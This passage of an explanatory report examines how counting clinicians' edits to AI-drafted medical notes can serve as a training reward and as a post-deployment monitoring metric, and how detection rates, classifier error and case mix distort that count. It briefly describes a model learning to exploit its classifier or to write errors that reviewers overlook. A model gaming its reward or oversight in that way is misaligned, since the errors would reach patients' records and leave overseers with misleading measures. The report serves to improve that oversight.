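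The judge did better when asked to list the facts in the transcript first, then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct notes. It still misses most omissions, but it could be enough to change the incentive. If every flag carries a penalty of 10 and doctors catch none of the omissions, an incomplete draft receives an average penalty of about 3.7. A complete draft that always needs trimming receives about 1.6, made up of 1 for the trimming and 0.6 for false alarms. Training would favour the complete draft, at least until the model learned which omissions the judge misses. Neither method could reliably detect that a fact was missing from one part of the note if another part mentioned it.

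The doctor's final version is not a safe substitute for the source. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 such discrepancies per note.

### Auditing drafts that nobody edited

Experts can also check a random sample of unedited drafts against the source, and the developer can penalize the errors they find. This gives training some information about errors that ordinary reviewers never catch. Suppose doctors catch 5% of a certain error, and experts audit 10% of the remaining drafts and always find it:

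> expected cost = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 10 = 1.45

The wrong draft is now penalized more heavily than the correct one, instead of half as heavily. Auditing 1% of the drafts with a penalty of 100 would give the same expected penalty, but training would depend on a few very large penalties. The effect would be smaller if experts missed some of the errors.

The experts need a fixed standard, because a loose one would also penalize good drafts. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit 565 notes from three commercial products and found a confirmed error in 31.3% of them. In a sample of the same notes, that share ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Changing only the reviewing models' instructions raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

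### Planted errors and a second classifier

A developer can plant errors in drafts to measure how often reviewers catch each kind, then set the penalty for that kind accordingly. If reviewers catch two of 40 planted omissions, or 5%, the material penalty must be more than 20 times the surface penalty for a complete draft to score better than a shorter one with such an omission. In a hospital, before a note reached the patient's record, software would have to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed.

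The results apply only to the kinds of error that the developer thought to plant. Automated reviewers miss the same kinds of error as the judges. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up as more systems were added.

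Finally, a developer should evaluate the model with a different classifier from the one used in training. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector of agreement risks exploiting its systematic errors, and the same applies to a materiality classifier. If the training classifier counts 40% fewer material edits after training and an independent one finds no change, the model has probably learned to produce errors whose corrections the first classifier mislabels as immaterial. But if the model has learned to write errors that reviewers overlook, both classifiers will count fewer material edits, because they judge only the edits that people made.

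## Monitoring deployed models through edits

Hospitals and companies also count edits to monitor a model after deployment. A dashboard might show the share of each month's AI-drafted notes that clinicians changed in substance. If that share falls from 20% in January to 17% in June, most people will assume the drafts have improved.

But the number depends on more than the drafts. Suppose 12% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians correct half of them. In another 8% of notes, clinicians make a material edit for some other reason, such as a test result that arrived after the visit. If no note belongs to both groups, the true rate is:

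> share with a material edit = error rate × detection rate + share edited for other reasons = 12% × 0.5 + 8% = 14%

A dashboard that uses a classifier to count material edits can misstate how common they are. Suppose 14% of notes have a material edit. If the classifier flags 80% of those notes and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the dashboard will show about 20%.

Edits for other reasons are common. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 AI drafts from a Melbourne hospital with the final notes and the transcripts. Clinicians made 872 additions, and 150 of these (17%) contained information that wasn't in the transcript. The share was 23% for additions to the management plan.

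Edits don't always improve a note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising doctors often edited the notes that an experimental chatbot wrote after interviewing patient actors. An independent panel found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans after the edits. The chatbot's notes were long, which may explain much of the editing.

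### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

If a hospital knows the classifier's sensitivity (another name for recall) and its specificity, it can work back from the dashboard to the true rate of material edits. The classifier flags some notes correctly and others by mistake:

> observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

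> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.8, a specificity of 0.9 and an observed rate of 20%, the true rate is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If the 20% comes from 2,000 notes and the two accuracies are known exactly, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 12% to 17%. But the accuracies are estimates too, and if the hospital measured each on only 100 labelled notes, the interval widens to about 6% to 22%. The table shows why, with the observed rate fixed at 20%.

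| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 12.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% |

Specificity matters most because most notes have no material edit, so a small change in the false alarm rate affects many notes. At a specificity of 0.80, false alarms would explain the whole 20%. Measuring specificity on 1,000 notes instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 11% to 18%.

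If the dashboard counts whole notes, the hospital also has to measure both accuracies on whole notes. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 92% of surface edits. If its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag 57% of notes with ten surface edits and 34% of notes with five. The dashboard's rate would therefore fall if clinicians stopped fixing minor style problems, even if they made just as many substantive corrections.

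The hospital should measure the classifier's accuracies again when the users, the type of document, or the drafting model changes. A classifier tested on clinic notes may be less accurate on discharge letters, which follow different conventions, and a new drafting model may make errors whose corrections are harder to classify.

The classifier can change too. When Fox and colleagues gave two language models the same strict instructions for finding errors in notes, one flagged 27.8% of the notes and the other 54.8%. If a vendor replaced the first model with the second, a dashboard could immediately show about twice as many problems. A hospital may not even know that the drafting software has changed, since none of the three products in that audit gave the researchers a version number. Repeating the measurements on a fixed schedule is safer than waiting for an announced update.

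### Rival explanations for a falling rate

Suppose the rate on the dashboard falls from 20% to 17%. With the original accuracies, the corrected rate falls from 14% to 10%. The table shows four changes that would each produce this result.

| What changed | Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Edited for other reasons | Corrected rate shown | Notes signed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
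| Nothing (starting point) | 12% | 50% | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| The model improved | 4% | 50% | 8% | 10% | 2% |
| Reviewers became tired or more trusting | 12% | 17% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| The cases became easier | 8% | 50% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| The classifier's sensitivity fell to 0.6 | 12% | 50% | 8% | 10% | 6% |

In the last row, the true rate of material edits is still 14%, but the classifier misses more of them and the hospital still corrects the measured rate using the old sensitivity.

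The first two explanations can both be true, because a better model may make its reviewers less careful. In Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doubts that anyone stays fully attentive to a fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones. UCSF has no technical means of confirming that a doctor has read a note before signing it. If errors fell from 12% to 8% of drafts but reviewers caught only a quarter of them, the dashboard would again show 10%, but 6% of signed notes would contain an error, the same as before.

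A hospital can't use a detection rate from another study to settle this, because the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

The mix of cases changes whenever a hospital gives the software to more people. In the UC Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues found that doctors changed a median of 8% of the words in family practice notes and 22% in paediatric notes. Suppose paediatricians make material edits to 30% of their notes and family doctors to 10%. If each group writes half the notes, the overall rate is 20%. If family doctors later write 90% of the notes, the overall rate falls to 12%, even though neither group has changed how it edits.

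The hospital can avoid this by calculating the rate for each group and always combining the groups in the same proportions. Zhou and colleagues found that edits to hedging language differed by vendor and specialty, and they call for this kind of adjustment in future work. The adjustment doesn't help if the cases within a group become easier.

### Hospitals that tracked editing

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, studied 1,868 doctors at a large American health network between May 2024 and November 2025, as they gained access to Abridge's drafting software. Doctors left about 80% to 90% of the AI's text unaltered throughout this period.

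However, when the researchers compared doctors with their own first month, the share was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve. They suggest that the software makes documentation less work, that doctors learn to give it better input, or that the mix of visits and users changed. The second explanation has some support, because the recordings also became about three minutes longer. But less careful checking would produce the same trend, and the study didn't measure errors in the notes.

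The size of the increase is also doubtful. The estimate for primary care doctors is 30.5 points, but they kept 80% to 85% of the text from the start, so a rise that large would take them past 100%. A separate analysis found that gaining access raised the share of text kept by 81 points, so months without access seem to count as zero. If some of those months were in the comparison group, they would inflate the trend.

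Aslim and colleagues also measured the share only in notes whose drafts the doctors kept, so a draft poor enough for the doctor to throw away would not lower the average. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, a study of a European health system, left out 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. Clinicians probably used some of these drafts unchanged, but they may have discarded others or edited them later in the records system, where the researchers couldn't see the changes. Leaving out such notes can greatly raise the measured rate of material edits. If 400 of 1,000 notes have recorded edits, and 80 of those notes have material edits, the rate is 20% without the unedited notes and 8% with them.

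A comparison group helps show how much revisions would have changed without the AI. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports a controlled trial in which the average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among doctors who received AI writing assistance and from 1.27 to 1.23 among doctors who didn't. The difference between the two trends was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the AI reduced revisions.

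UCSF monitors its AI tools with a platform called IMPACC. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how a panel of clinicians, researchers and technical staff chose the measures for software that drafts notes. The panel rated each proposed measure from 1 to 9 and kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility.

Jinoos Yazdany, who leads the platform, presented some of the work at a workshop in April 2026. The framework in Yazdany's slides, *AI and the Clinical Note* (2026), includes software use, effects on workflow, automation bias and loss of skill. The slides cite work by Garcia-Agundez and colleagues (2026) on whether editing is changing over time, with separate results for the history of the present illness and for the assessment and plan. In the conclusions, Yazdany names automation bias as a concern but doesn't state whether editing is increasing or decreasing.

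Tracking the sections separately makes sense because doctors may use them differently. Yazdany never uses the software's assessment and plan, because writing that section is part of working out what to do. When a doctor writes a section from scratch, the difference between the draft and the final version is weak evidence of errors in the draft. The slides also show that the average progress note grew by about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. If drafts get longer and doctors make the same corrections, the percentage of words changed will fall.

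Clinicians also give feedback through comments. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that users submitted about drafting software. The comments pointed to several safety risks from transcription errors, above all in medication and treatment. Unlike an edit, a comment can explain what went wrong, but the clinician still has to notice the problem first.

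### Telling the explanations apart

A hospital can check the classifier for drift by running it every month on the same few hundred pairs of drafts and final versions that experts have labelled. If the results change by more than they do between two runs on the same day, the classifier has drifted.

The hospital can test the drafting software by replaying the same recorded visits and counting errors the same way each time. This shows whether the model has improved, regardless of who is using it or which patients come in. Fox and colleagues ran this test once on three products, using 142 consultations, and released their procedure for others to repeat.

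Fixed test cases can still differ from real ones. The products in that audit had no access to patient records, and access would have prevented them from inventing identities and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the share of notes with a confirmed error from 31.3% to 24.8%. A fixed set also goes out of date as new drugs and clinics appear, and a vendor that has seen the cases can adjust its product to do well on them.

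Neither test measures the reviewers. For that, experts have to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, including notes that nobody edited. Suppose a hospital signs 10,000 AI-drafted notes in a month and its experts read 100 from each of three groups:

| Group | Notes | Errors remaining in sample of 100 | Estimated notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as materially edited | 2,000 | 18 | 360 |
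| Edited but not flagged | 6,000 | 2 | 120 |
| Not edited | 2,000 | 6 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 600 (6%) |

The experts found errors that clinicians had missed in 26 of 300 notes, or 8.7%, but the groups differ in size, so the hospital has to weight them, which gives an estimate of 6%. If the experts also find that clinicians corrected an error in another 6% of notes, the detection rate is about 50%. A falling edit rate then suggests that the model is making fewer errors only if the detection rate has not fallen too.

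Even with 300 notes, the 95% interval around the 6% estimate runs from about 4% to 8%, so the hospital could barely detect a rise to 10%. The experts may also have to work quickly. At the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, the recordings and transcripts are available for only 30 days.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Experts miss errors too. If two of them check the same notes without conferring, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors neither found. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If they also found half of all the others, their 30 errors are half of the total:

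> estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate the size of animal populations. With numbers this small, the total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that the reviewers find errors independently, so the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first one found than any other error. This assumption fails when some errors are hard to spot, because both reviewers tend to miss them. Suppose the notes also contain 40 omissions that neither reviewer can spot. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100. This could happen in practice because people tend to miss omissions. Language models tend to miss them too, so replacing one reviewer with a model may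 not help much.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on medication and the other on the patient's history, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will overestimate how many remain.

It can also be hard to decide whether two reviewers found the same error. Fox and colleagues had 618 confirmed findings, some of which described the same problem. One way of grouping them gave about 265 distinct errors, and another gave between 352 and 529. If the hospital in the example above failed to match five of the 20 shared errors, its estimated total would rise from 60 to 80.

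The clinician who signed the note can serve as one of the two reviewers if the hospital counts only the edits that correct errors. The expert should then see the draft and the recording but not the final version.

### Decisions based on the rate

A rise in the rate of material edits is a good reason to start a review. The model may have become worse, the cases may have become harder, or the classifier may be raising more false alarms, and the hospital would want to know about any of these. According to UCSF's *IMPACC News*, IMPACC aims to provide continuous automated monitoring with set criteria for when people should step in.

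These criteria have to allow for chance. If each of 20 specialties produces 100 notes a month and the dashboard's usual rate is 20%, a specialty's monthly figure will normally fall between about 12% and 28%. About one specialty a month will fall outside that range even if nothing has changed. Someone has to look into each alert. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at the same workshop as Yazdany's, Lee warns of dashboards that no one has the staff to act on.

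The rate can also help a hospital choose which notes its experts should read, or compare the same doctors' editing before and after an update. A sudden change after the update would be worth investigating, although the doctors may have started checking the new version more carefully.

A low or falling correction rate can't justify less checking or show that the software is safe. Even if a hospital knew that clinicians corrected errors in exactly 6% of notes, 7.5% of drafts would contain errors if clinicians caught 80% of them, and 30% would if they caught 20%. The rate also doesn't show what happens to the errors they missed. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should follow errors after a note is signed, because later notes, referrals and other AI tools can copy them.

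Some edits need individual review, whatever the overall edit rate. Yazdany describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, which suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the AI's note read "Continue tacrolimus." Correcting that line would add only one edit to a dashboard that counts thousands.
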